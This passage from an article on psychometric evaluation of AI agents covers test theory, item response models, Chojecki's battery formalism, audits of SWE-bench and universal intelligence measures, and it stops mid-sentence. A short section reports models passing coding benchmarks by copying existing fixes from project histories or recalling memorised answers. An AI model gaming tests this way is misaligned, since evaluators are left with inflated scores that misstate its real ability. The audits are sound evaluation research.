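# Psychometric evaluation of AI agents: scoring autonomy and intelligence from test batteries

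## Psychometric testing and its use on machines

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities and traits with tests. Examiners can't observe an ability directly, so they use a person's answers to infer something about the person that will hold for other questions on other days. Psychometric evaluation of AI agents applies the same inference to software. An agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps. It consists of a model and a scaffold, the surrounding software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The evaluator runs the agent on a test battery and turns the results into a score for autonomy or intelligence. A battery is a set of tasks grouped into families, with scoring rules, pass marks and a record of resources used.

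Early in the twentieth century, Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon built the first intelligence test to distinguish schoolchildren with mental disabilities from those with behaviour problems, according to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), a paper on defining and testing intelligence in AI.

### How a battery yields an estimate of ability

Psychologists pool scores from many tasks because performance on any single task reflects practice, luck and familiarity with the material as well as the ability of interest. How useful the pooled score is depends on its reliability, norms and construct validity.

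Reliability is the consistency of a score. In classical test theory, every observed score is the sum of a true score and random error, and reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 and the test has a reliability of 0.91, the typical error is 15 × √(1 − 0.91) = 4.5 points, so a person who scores 110 today might well score 104 or 115 next week with no change in ability.

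Norms relate a test score to the scores of a reference population. A raw score of 34 out of 50 means little until the publisher has given the test to a large sample of the people it is meant for. Modern IQ scales set the average of that sample at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. A score of 130 is therefore two standard deviations above the average, and about 2 per cent of the population scores higher. An IQ is a position within a population and, unlike length, has no fixed unit.

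Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality its makers say it measures. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that testers establish it by checking a network of predictions. For example, scores on a new anxiety test should agree with scores on older ones, pick out patients whom doctors have diagnosed with anxiety, and correlate only weakly with vocabulary size. A successful prediction is stronger evidence the more surprising it would be if the theory behind the test were wrong.

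Some of the evidence comes from correlations between tasks. Charles Spearman reported in 1904, a year before Binet and Simon published their scale, that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on seemingly unrelated kinds, and he put this down to a single general factor, g. Factor analysis is the method for working back from such correlations to the factors behind them. In its simplest form the score on task *i* is

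X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

where ξ is the unobserved ability, α_i is a constant for the task, ε_i is error, and λ_i, the factor loading, is the strength with which the ability shows up in that task. With every quantity on a standard scale, the model implies that the correlation between two tasks equals the product of their loadings. Tests of vocabulary, puzzles and number series with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.56 (vocabulary with puzzles), 0.48 (vocabulary with number series) and 0.42 (puzzles with number series). The analyst starts from the observed correlations, looks for the loadings that best reproduce them, and checks how good the fit is. The whole procedure rests on differences between people. One person's scores have no correlations, so g summarises how a population varies and does not by itself identify a mechanism in anyone's head.

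A single factor seldom fits the whole table, because some groups of tasks correlate more strongly than g alone would imply. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, the dominant account of human cognitive abilities, therefore has three strata: g at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow, task-specific skills at the bottom. One of the broad abilities is working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while doing something with it. A psychologist might test it by reading out digits for the person to repeat in reverse, or by reading out a list and repeatedly changing its entries. The psychologist then combines the scores from several such tasks so that skill with digits does not affect the result too much.

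### Item response theory

Classical test theory works with total scores. Item response theory models the chance of passing each task separately, which lets an analyst compare people who took different tasks. Its two-parameter logistic model is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty lie on the same scale, usually with zero at the population average and one unit equal to one standard deviation. When they are equal, the chance of passing a task is one half. The discrimination parameter *a* sets how steeply that chance rises as ability passes difficulty.

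If a task has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination (a) of 1.5, a(ability − difficulty) is 0.75 for a person with an ability of 1. That person's chance of passing is 1/(1 + exp(−0.75)), or 0.68. A person of average ability (0) has a chance of 0.32. With a discrimination of 3, the chances would be 0.82 and 0.18, so the task would separate the two people better.

In practice, the analyst reasons backwards from a record of passes and failures to the ability level that would make that record most probable. This works if one ability drives performance on all the tasks and if, among people of equal ability, success on one task does not help predict success on another.

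### From ANALOGY to psychometric AI

Chollet traces the idea of using intelligence tests on machines to a 1964 proposal by Green. At about the same time, Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric analogies of the kind found in such tests (figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which other figure?). Allen Newell made the suggestion again in 1973, and *AI Psychometrics* (2026) recounts that he proposed standard tests such as the Wechsler and Stanford-Binet scales. In the 2000s, Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues refined the approach and named it "Psychometric AI".

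Chollet objects that developers can read the tests, work out the abstract form of a problem, and write the solution into the program, much as Evans did. The developers have then solved the test, and the machine has only carried out their solution. Skill therefore means something different in a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, which is evidence of a general capacity that could have been applied to something else. A chess program can reach the same strength without that capacity.

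José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues instead proposed "universal psychometrics", which extends psychological measurement to any intelligent system, including animals. Chollet prefers this approach. He recommends that AI testers keep psychometrics' use of task batteries, with tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, and its explicit standards of reliability, validity, standardisation and freedom from bias. A test for both people and machines should not, for instance, be biased towards fast reaction times. He would not treat the list of human abilities as a strict template or test acquired abilities such as reading. Many multi-task suites of the 2010s fell short of his standard because their tasks were public and developers could practise on them. He proposed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of grid puzzles that presuppose only the kind of knowledge people are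 born with or acquire very early.

McPherson (2021), in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, compared psychometric test batteries with single pass-or-fail challenges, in which an agent must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, found a successful business, or surprise its creators with an artefact they cannot explain. He judged both on twelve criteria from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, including validity, informativeness, bias and practicality, and preferred batteries on every one. A battery gives a number rather than a yes or no, so it shows small improvements and makes two agents easy to compare. It also needs no panel of judges. His case for validity is weaker because it relies on the tasks being unknown to the agent and its makers, which he grants is true of only some batteries, and on correlations with later performance, for which he offers no data.

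### Assumptions that fail for AI agents

Psychologists can take a good deal for granted about the people who sit their tests. Much of it does not hold for an agent.

Human norms are based on a population that exists before the test, and AI has no obvious equivalent. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025, revised May 2026) note that one public leaderboard has some 4,500 language models, many derived from a few originals. Because a prompt can change a model's answers so much, they see no agreement on whether a model should count as one individual or as a population of possible respondents. Reliability also suffers, because it depends on how much the test-takers differ. The test with a typical error of 4.5 points had a reliability of 0.91 in a varied population. Among leading models whose true scores had a standard deviation of only 4.5, its reliability would be 0.5, meaning half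 the variation in their scores would be noise.

Test designers also assume that nobody has practised on the items, but language models learn from much of the public internet, where many tests are published. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) evaluates 21 models on four widely used questionnaires, all in English. The models could accurately recall items, had learned how the items were scored, and could adjust their answers to reach a score the researchers had asked for. The finding about recall carries over directly to tasks with a right answer. The finding about adjusting answers does not, because it depends on respondents being free to choose whichever answer gives the score they want.

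In people, different mental abilities are correlated, which makes g useful and lets a short test stand in for a long one. Under the logistic model, if two tasks are two units of difficulty apart and each has a discrimination of 1.5, a person who passes exactly one of them is about twenty times as likely to have passed the easier one as the harder one, whatever the person's ability. An agent that regularly passes tasks people find hard and fails ones they find easy does not fit a scale built from human results. Its overall score can then depend heavily on how subjects are weighted. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test for language models, which has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Over those two subjects, a model that gets 90 per cent in law and 50 per cent in chemistry would average 84 per cent, and one with the opposite profile 56 per cent.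 The concept of general intelligence gives no reason to weight law more heavily. Scores on different AI benchmarks do correlate, but Sühr and colleagues note that the common cause might be the amount of computing power used in training.

Developers can replace an agent's scaffold between test runs, whereas a person takes a whole examination with the same brain. If the scaffold gives the agent a file for notes, a test of working memory becomes a test of whether the agent takes notes. That may be exactly what a customer wants to know, but the score then describes not the model alone but the model and scaffold together, under the settings of that run.

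The last difference between testing people and testing agents is the resources they can use. Chollet objected that developers can "buy" skill with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge. They can also raise an agent's score by giving it more resources during the test. In the earlier example, a person of average ability had a 0.32 chance of passing a task. If an agent with the same chance may make five independent attempts and submit any that works, its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.68⁵, or about 0.86. An analyst who saw only that pass rate would place the agent's ability at about 1.7, roughly the top 5 per cent of people, even though the agent had only been given more attempts, at up to five times the cost. Human examinations control resources by limiting time and preventing outside help. For an agent, the evaluator has to record time, tokens (the units of text a model processes)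 and money as part of the result.

### Whether AI should take human tests at all

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop giving AI systems human tests and build new ones. They compare the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the device may show a number even though the arm has no pulse. They argue that test makers calibrate a psychological test on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and that its loadings may not hold outside that population. Even if the loadings did hold, the trait itself might not carry over, since psychologists arrived at it by studying people with bodies and social lives.

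Part of their case concerns how easily a study can seem to find human traits in a model. Personality questionnaires often use a scale from 1 to 5, and human averages lie near the middle (between 2.89 and 3.66 in one reference sample). Such questionnaires also score some items in reverse. A model that answers "4" to all of ten items, five of them reversed, gets five 4s and five 2s, an average of 3.0. It looks like a balanced human being and has responded to nothing. To rule out cases of this kind Sühr and colleagues want evidence of measurement invariance. That is the condition that, among test-takers with the same level of the trait, the distribution of scores is the same whichever group they belong to:

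F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here g stands for the group (people or language models), not Spearman's factor. One way to test the condition is to estimate the loadings separately for each group and compare them. If they differ, either the test is faulty or the trait is not the same thing in both groups.

Experiments give the argument some support. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave human tests of sexism, racism and morality to 17 models and compared the scores with the models' behaviour in practical tasks. The scores did not match the behaviour, and in some cases the correlation was negative. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) reports that models often refuse to answer unaltered human scales. It also covers eight languages, because a model's results may change with the language more than a bilingual person's tend to. All of this evidence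 comes from language models answering questions about attitudes and traits. It applies less directly to an agent that has to book a flight or repair a program, because a test of those tasks measures behaviour directly.

No point-by-point rebuttal of Sühr and colleagues has become prominent, but other researchers have continued with the psychometric approach. *AI Psychometrics* treats the reliability and validity of these tests on language models as questions to investigate case by case. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes to study artificial agents as "psychometric subjects" without assuming that they are psychological subjects in the human sense. It thus keeps the methods but drops the claim that Sühr and colleagues attack. Sühr and colleagues themselves discuss Moritz Hardt's defence of ordinary benchmarks. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, the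 models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models, at least models trained on the same data, but deny that this makes the scores measurements or justifies comparing models with people.

The two sides are closer than the title of the *Position* paper suggests. The objection is strong against a statement such as "this model has an IQ of 120", which assumes a shared trait and a shared population. A report that a model correctly answered 80 per cent of the questions in a law examination depends on neither assumption, provided nobody infers that the model can practise law. Sühr and colleagues also point out that evaluators of models, unlike testers of people, can reorder the answer options and run the same model again, or give several models the same extra training before a test so that they are equally prepared. Evaluators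 can therefore check some of the failed assumptions by experiment.

### Chojecki's framework

Przemyslaw Chojecki of ulam.ai published three papers in November and December 2025 that try to formalize tests for AI agents mathematically. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes levels from fixed office automation to superintelligence, ten measured axes such as planning, memory and tool use, and a composite score called the AAI-Index (for Autonomous AI). *Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space* (2025) treats the test battery as a mathematical object, sets out four axioms for a reasonable score, and argues that strong results on enough well-spread batteries can certify an agent's performance on all the others. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) is a short synthesis that adds a theory of self-improvement. The work is theoretical, with no released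 benchmark and no tests of real agents. Chojecki outlines six suites of tasks under the name OWA-Bench but leaves the tasks to future papers, and the figures in his one illustrative simulation are synthetic.

There has been little follow-up so far. *Mathematics and Coding are Universal AI Benchmarks* appeared in December 2025 and builds on the second paper's space of all batteries, which is defined without reference to any particular agents or score. Independent applications and criticism may exist, but none has become prominent.

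Chojecki's position in the dispute over human tests is mixed. Most of his axes concern work, such as operating tools under changing conditions or finishing tasks at a given cost, and do not rely on human psychology. But he also borrows from CHC theory. He would add short tests of working memory and other broad abilities to the battery, set the top of some scales by the performance of well-educated adults, and require minimum scores on these tests before an agent could move up a level. Human performance can serve as a reference line without any claim about shared traits, as long as people and agents attempt the same tasks. But treating the minimum scores as evidence of a human-like cognitive ability would require a test of measurement invariance, which nobody can run until the battery exists.

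## What a test battery contains and what it records about an agent

Chojecki defines the battery before any score, because a score can use only what the battery has recorded. The definition appears in two of his papers, the one on levels of autonomy (the scale paper) and the one on the space of all batteries (the moduli paper). In both, Chojecki writes a battery as a list of eight parts:

(T, F, S, Q*, μ, D, Π, R)

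| Symbol | Part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| T | Tasks | A finite set of jobs, each with a starting situation and a rule for when it ends |
| F | Families | Sorts the tasks into groups, with every task in exactly one group |
| S | Scoring maps | One per task; turns the record of a run into a quality score from 0 to 1 |
| Q* | Thresholds | The lowest score on each task that counts as a pass |
| μ | Sampling law | Sets how often each combination of task, seed and drift comes up |
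| D | Drifts | Controlled changes to a task's environment |
| Π | Seeds | Numbers that fix the random details of a run, so that others can recreate it |
| R | Resources | Determines how the evaluator records time, tokens and money |

Seeds and drifts both vary a task, but for different purposes. In ChangeSurf, one of the suites Chojecki outlines for OWA-Bench, an agent has to reach a fixed goal on a website, such as making a reservation. The seed picks one of many ordinary versions of the site, with its own layout and field names. The drift then alters that version by renaming a label, moving parts of the page or adding a screen. Because the evaluator controls the size of the change, they can measure how quickly performance falls as the site moves away from what the agent expects.

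The two papers treat resources (R) slightly differently. In the scale paper, R converts everything the agent did into a single cost. In the moduli paper, R is a set of separate quantities, so an evaluator can still tell a slow, cheap run from a fast, expensive one.

### One run, step by step

To start a run of the reservation task, the evaluator draws a task, a seed and a drift from the sampling law. The testing software builds that version of the website, and the agent works on it until it finishes or runs out of budget. Meanwhile, the software records everything the agent does in a log called the trace.

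The scoring map takes the trace and returns a quality score, q. It might give 0.7 if the agent booked the right hotel on the right dates but chose the wrong room. The evaluator records a pass if q is at least the threshold, so this run passes with a threshold of 0.55.

In the scale paper, the evaluator also takes from the trace the cost, the number of actions the agent took without interruption, and the plan depth. Plan depth is the length of the longest chain of actions in which each one depended on the one before. If the agent had to search before it could choose a room, and choose a room before it could pay, the depth is 3, even if it clicked fourteen times. Elsewhere in the paper, Chojecki describes depth as the smallest depth at which the agent solves the task. The two definitions can give different depths for an agent that takes an unnecessary detour, since the detour can raise its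 depth only under the first.

The evaluator repeats the procedure many times with independently drawn seeds and drifts. The average score on a task estimates what Chojecki calls the agent's capability on that task. To find the margin of error, the evaluator resamples the recorded runs many times and measures how much the average varies (the bootstrap).

### The agent representation

An average discards most of what the runs have shown. The moduli paper therefore keeps the whole distribution. Chojecki defines the agent representation as the joint probability distribution of

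(q(t) for every task t in T, r)

where r is the list of resources used. If a battery has four tasks and records time, tokens and money, each observation is a list of seven numbers, and the representation gives the probability of every possible list. Formally, it is a probability distribution on the space [0,1]^T × ℝ^d, where d is the number of resources and no resource is negative.

The joint distribution of an agent's results matters when a customer needs several tasks done together. Suppose two agents each pass task 1 half the time and task 2 half the time. The first agent passes either both or neither, depending on whether the website has changed. The second passes or fails each task independently. Despite having the same pass rate on each task, the first agent completes both tasks in 50 per cent of attempts and the second in 25 per cent.

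To observe such a difference, an evaluator needs a score for every task in a single observation, but Chojecki's definition draws one task at a time and leaves open how to combine them. The natural solution is to count one pass through the whole battery as one observation and add up the resources. But if every task in that pass has its own independent seed and drift, and the agent starts each task afresh, the scores will be independent by construction. Two tasks' scores will be linked only if the tasks share conditions, for instance if the same renamed field affects both.

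The moduli paper uses the letter q for the score in some places and for the pass in others. If an agent scores 0.5 and 0.3 on two tasks with a threshold of 0.55, its average q is 0.4 when q means the score and 0 when q means the pass, since it passes neither task.

### Conditions for an admissible battery

Chojecki calls an eight-part battery admissible if it meets five conditions meant to make its results statistically sound, hard to game and comparable over time.

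The scoring rules must be proper. In forecasting, where the term comes from, a rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probability they actually believe. Squared error is proper. If an agent believes that a parcel has a 0.7 chance of arriving on time, an answer of 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.21 and an answer of 1 has 0.30. With absolute error, the same answers have expected errors of 0.42 and 0.30, so the agent would do better to exaggerate. The condition is clear for tasks answered with a probability, but most OWA-Bench tasks require a reservation, a report or a working program, and it is hard to say what a proper rule would be for those. The moduli paper drops the condition and requires only a score between 0 and 1.

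Every family must contain at least five tasks, so that one lucky success does not decide the family's result. Five is a low minimum. If an agent's true pass rate in a family is one half, its measured pass rate on five tasks has a standard error of √(0.25/5), or 0.22. Three passes out of five therefore do little to distinguish a true pass rate of 40 per cent from one of 80 per cent.

The sampling law must also give every intended size of drift a nonzero probability. Otherwise an evaluator could claim to test robustness while drawing only mild drifts. But the condition sets no minimum probability, so a battery satisfies it even if severe drifts occur in only one run in a thousand. An evaluation of 100 runs would then have only about a 10 per cent chance of including one.

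The evaluator has to use the same resource accounting for every agent on a leaderboard. If the evaluator lowered the price of a token for later agents, they would look cheaper without having improved.

The last condition is that others must be able to repeat the evaluation. The evaluator deposits snapshots of the environment, with checksums to prove that nobody has altered them, and discloses the seeds. In the plan for OWA-Bench, the seeds stay in escrow until the evaluation is over, so developers cannot prepare for the exact versions their agent will face. Once the seeds are published, the next round needs new ones. The seeds reproduce only the environment, so an agent that makes random choices of its own may behave differently on the same website. An outside group also cannot rerun an agent whose developer has withdrawn the model.

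### An example with four tasks

A small battery shows how much depends on these choices. It has two planning tasks (t1 and t2) and two tool-use tasks (t3 and t4), all with a threshold of 0.55. The planning tasks might be scheduling a building crew and routing a delivery van, and the tool-use tasks might be fetching records from an online service and filling in a web form. The battery is not admissible because each family has fewer than the minimum of five tasks, but using two keeps the arithmetic short.

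| | t1 (planning) | t2 (planning) | t3 (tool use) | t4 (tool use) | Mean score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.625 | 2 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.600 | 4 |

Suppose each agent's scores stay the same from run to run and both agents use the same resources. Agent A has the higher mean score, but agent B passes twice as many tasks. A company that needs excellent plans and has people to handle the web forms would choose A, while one that needs all four jobs done to a minimum standard would choose B.

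Both comparisons can change even when the agents stay the same. The first depends on the sampling law. If three-quarters of the runs are planning tasks, A averages about 0.74 over all runs and B still averages 0.60. If three-quarters are tool-use tasks, A falls to about 0.51. The second comparison depends on the thresholds. If the evaluator raises them from 0.55 to 0.65, B passes no tasks and A still passes two.

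B's lead in passes is less secure when scores vary from run to run. If each score is normally distributed around its value in the table with a standard deviation of 0.1, B has a 69 per cent chance of passing each task and passes about 2.8 on average. A passes about 2.3, since its planning scores are well above the threshold and it sometimes passes t3 by chance. The agent representation contains all of this information, which the table of averages leaves out.

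### What scores and resources leave out

The representation omits the action count, the plan depth and the trace itself. *Mathematics and Coding are Universal AI Benchmarks* splits the process into two steps. First the agent turns tasks into traces with a record of resources. Then the scoring maps lose this information by reducing each trace to a number.

As a result, two of the ten axes in Chojecki's composite index cannot be calculated from the representation, although he treats them as if they could. He defines the autonomy axis from the action counts and the planning axis from the plan depths, but two agents with identical scores and costs may have taken very different numbers of actions.

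Counting actions as one more resource would not repair the definition, because a single resource entry records only the total, and the autonomy axis needs the count for each task. The axis caps each task's count so that one very long run cannot dominate the score. With a cap of 20, an agent that takes 20 actions on each of four tasks gets a raw autonomy score of 1. An agent that takes 65 actions on one task and 5 on each of the other three gets 0.44. Both agents would have the same resource entry of 80 actions.

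The fix is to enlarge the space so that each observation also includes an action count and a plan depth for every task. This is easy to write down, but Chojecki's later results about the space, including his account of which changes leave a battery essentially the same, would then have to cover the new entries. Memory over time needs less work because, in the scale paper, the same job after a one-day delay and after a thirty-day delay can count as two tasks, and the existing list can hold both scores.

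Even the enlarged record would contain little about how an agent reached its result. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) gives some evidence that this information is useful. The study used 30 tasks, most of them classic experiments from cognitive psychology, and recorded features of how each participant's behaviour unfolded as well as the final performance. The agents performed about as well as people on many tasks, but the process features still clearly separated the two groups on most of the 30. Because the study compared people with agents, it does not establish how often two agents with equal scores differ in process. Not every customer needs to know an agent's method if the work is good and conditions stay the same. The method matters more for predicting what the agent will do on a task outside the battery.

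The trace also matters when an agent passes a test by cheating. According to *The Decoder*'s "OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken", the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped the coding test SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied existing fixes from the projects' histories. A copied fix gets the same score as an original one, and only the trace shows the difference. Chojecki's plan for OWA-Bench requires evaluators to keep action logs and records of tool use, so an auditor could look for copying there, but a score calculated from the representation alone could not take copying into account.

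### When the scoring map is wrong

Two audits of widely used coding tests show that a scoring map can measure the quality of the work very badly, contrary to what we have assumed so far.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that solves it. The scoring map is a set of automated tests that the agent cannot see. Some tests check that the problem is fixed, others check that the rest of the program still works, and the change must pass them all. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewing each one, and published 500 that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified.

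OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that many of the benchmark's 500 tasks were faulty. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 per cent).

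In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and failed correct solutions over details that weren't in the description. In one task, the agent had to make a diagram tool show the types of variables. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, but that name wasn't in the description, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered work that wasn't in the description. For example, one task was described as a single fix to a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three separate problems. Another 5.1 per cent of tasks had other faults.

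The 59.4 per cent applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, where faulty tests are most likely. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4 per cent of all 500, and the 362 tasks outside that group may contain more. If no agent could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6 per cent. The best published result had reached 80.9 per cent.

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different developers for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. A bad scoring map and a leaked answer therefore make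 each other worse, because when a description omits something the tests require, a model that has seen the answer has an advantage that skill cannot replace.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of this test too. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the 731. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the test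 was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The audit found overly strict tests and incomplete or misleading instructions, but also tests that checked too little, so that an unfinished solution could pass. Engineers named insufficient checking as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, against 4.1 per cent in the review by AI agents. Scores on SWE-bench Pro can therefore be too high as well as too low. A pass rate of 80.3 per cent means about 587 passes on 731 tasks. If 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so at least 105 of the passes came on broken tasks. If 200 were broken, the lower count, at least 56 did.

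OpenAI has an interest in the result because its own models take these tests, but its estimate has some independent support. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's audit of the full set, which found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. That range excludes tasks whose tests check too little, so it is broadly compatible with OpenAI's higher estimate.

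A statistical check of the results might not have exposed the faults. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* records the results of 134 agents on 500 tasks, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The lab fitted an item response model, with one ability per agent and one difficulty per task, to four-fifths of the results and tested it on the rest. Given a random pass and a random failure from the held-out results, the model assigned the pass a higher probability of success about 94 per cent of the time. This is a very good fit, but the model can't distinguish a hard task from one whose tests fail correct solutions.

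More runs would not have helped either, because they reduce random error but don't correct a faulty scoring map. Chojecki's admissibility conditions also don't require a check that a scoring map accepts good work and rejects bad work. An evaluator could check this before testing any agent by writing several different correct solutions to each task, adding a few deliberately incomplete ones, and scoring them all.

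## Autonomy and intelligence as quantities to be measured

With a sound scoring map, an evaluator knows how good one piece of work was, but claims about agents are usually broader. A single overall score can conflate four different quantities. Capability is how well an agent does a task. Generality is the range of kinds of task on which it does well enough. Autonomy is how long it can work without human help. Intelligence has no agreed definition. Chollet recounts that when two dozen prominent psychologists were asked to define it in 1986, they all gave somewhat different answers.

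In the battery with two planning tasks and two tool-use tasks, one agent can be more capable than another but less general. Chojecki measures raw generality as the share of families in which the agent's average quality reaches a threshold. Suppose that threshold is 0.55 for both families. Agent A averages 0.85 on planning and 0.40 on tool use, so it reaches the threshold in one of the two families and its generality is 0.5. Agent B averages 0.60 on both, so its generality is 1. Agent A is slightly more capable (0.625 against 0.600) but only half as general. These scores don't show how autonomous either agent is, and whether they are relevant to intelligence depends on how intelligence is defined.

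### Intelligence as reward across all environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. To make this exact, they model everything as an exchange of signals. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, over and over. Games, puzzles and jobs all fit this scheme if the environment gives out rewards for the right things. The intelligence of an agent π is then

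Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^{−K(μ)} V_μ^π

E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V_μ^π is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because nobody can spread equal weight over infinitely many environments. They favour simpler environments because they think an intelligent agent should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what it has seen.

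"Universal Intelligence" uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Deep Blue earns a high reward in chess, but chess is only one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude learning program that remembers which action earned the most reward after each observation, and repeats it nine times out of ten, scores higher because it earns a little reward in almost every environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the best expected reward, gets the highest score, but no computer can run it.

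The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter fix the language by choosing a reference machine, a computer that can run any program. Suppose there are only two environments, a guessing game and a maze, whose shortest programs are 3 and 5 bits long (real ones would be far longer). Their weights are then 1/8 and 1/32. One agent has an expected reward of 0.9 in the game and 0.1 in the maze, and another has 0.5 and 1. Weighting and adding these rewards gives the first agent a score of 0.116 and the second 0.094. On a different machine, the game might need 5 bits and the maze 3. The scores would then be 0.041 and 0.141, reversing the ranking.

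Legg and Hutter point out that changing the machine changes program lengths by at most a constant, because a program for one machine can run on another if a translator is added to it. They expect the constant to be small for reasonable machines. But a difference of c bits can multiply a weight by 2^c, so even 10 bits can multiply it by 1,024.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves how bad the effect can get, using a version of the measure that gives later rewards less weight. In one environment, an agent gets zero reward forever if it starts with the action AIXI would choose, and full reward forever if it starts with any other. A suitable reference machine can give this environment nearly all of the weight, so that AIXI scores close to 0 and any agent that starts differently scores close to 1. By a related argument, a reference machine can be chosen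 so that an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

The proof relies on contrived machines, which Leike and Hutter call unnatural. It does not show that two ordinary programming languages would rank real agents very differently. But nobody has a satisfactory criterion for a natural machine. In 2010, Müller looked for a stable weighting of machines based on how easily they simulate one another, but no such weighting exists. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is relative to the chosen machine. The same problem is easier to see in a test battery, where an evaluator picks the sampling law by hand and can change a ranking by picking a different one.

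Weighting environments by simplicity also causes problems. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that nearly all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 determine almost the whole score. The score also cannot be computed exactly, because no program can find the complexity K of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that the definition is unsuitable for testing real agents directly, and their approximation samples random programs as environments. Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, reply that random sampling seldom produces a complex environment. A similar attempt by Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe used a hundred thousand environments, most of which meant nothing individually, so the total could not show what an agent was good at. Pereyda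 and Holder prefer to start from existing tests and place them by complexity and dissimilarity, but so far they have worked only with simple domains.

### Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

Legg and Hutter's measure credits performance without asking where it came from. Leike and Hutter note that an agent could do well simply by storing AIXI's first k actions in a table, provided k is large enough that later rewards hardly count. Chollet's definition would not credit such an agent in the same way. For him, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks, given its priors (the knowledge built into it), its experience and the difficulty of generalizing from that experience. Leaving out some weights and the sum over possible courses of training, the formula has the shape

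intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Generalization difficulty is high when the test situations differ greatly from those the system practised on. Suppose two agents reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5. If priors and experience add up to 2 units for the first agent and 10 for the second, the task contributes 0.5/2 = 0.25 to the first agent's intelligence score and 0.5/10 = 0.05 to the second's. The same skill is therefore evidence of greater intelligence in the first agent. The table of AIXI's actions would count as a very large prior.

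Chollet therefore accepts skill as evidence of a machine's intelligence only when the task itself consists of learning many new skills. He still sees a use for tests of skill. If a company wants an agent only to process one kind of invoice, performance on those invoices is the right measure. That measure becomes inadequate when the job may change in ways the developer did not plan for.

Chollet's definition shares the difficulty with the reference machine because it uses the same mathematics of program lengths. Its terms also cannot be computed exactly, and the evaluator must choose the scope of tasks. Chollet explicitly limits that scope to human-like intelligence. A more immediate obstacle for a commercial language model is that the evaluator rarely knows what was in the training data and so cannot calculate the denominator. Chollet's grid puzzles limit how much past experience can help,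 but they do not measure how much experience the model has had.

### Chojecki's autonomy axis

Chojecki bases his autonomy axis on capped action counts. If a(t) is the number of uninterrupted actions on task t and H is the cap, which the evaluator chooses for each domain, the raw score is

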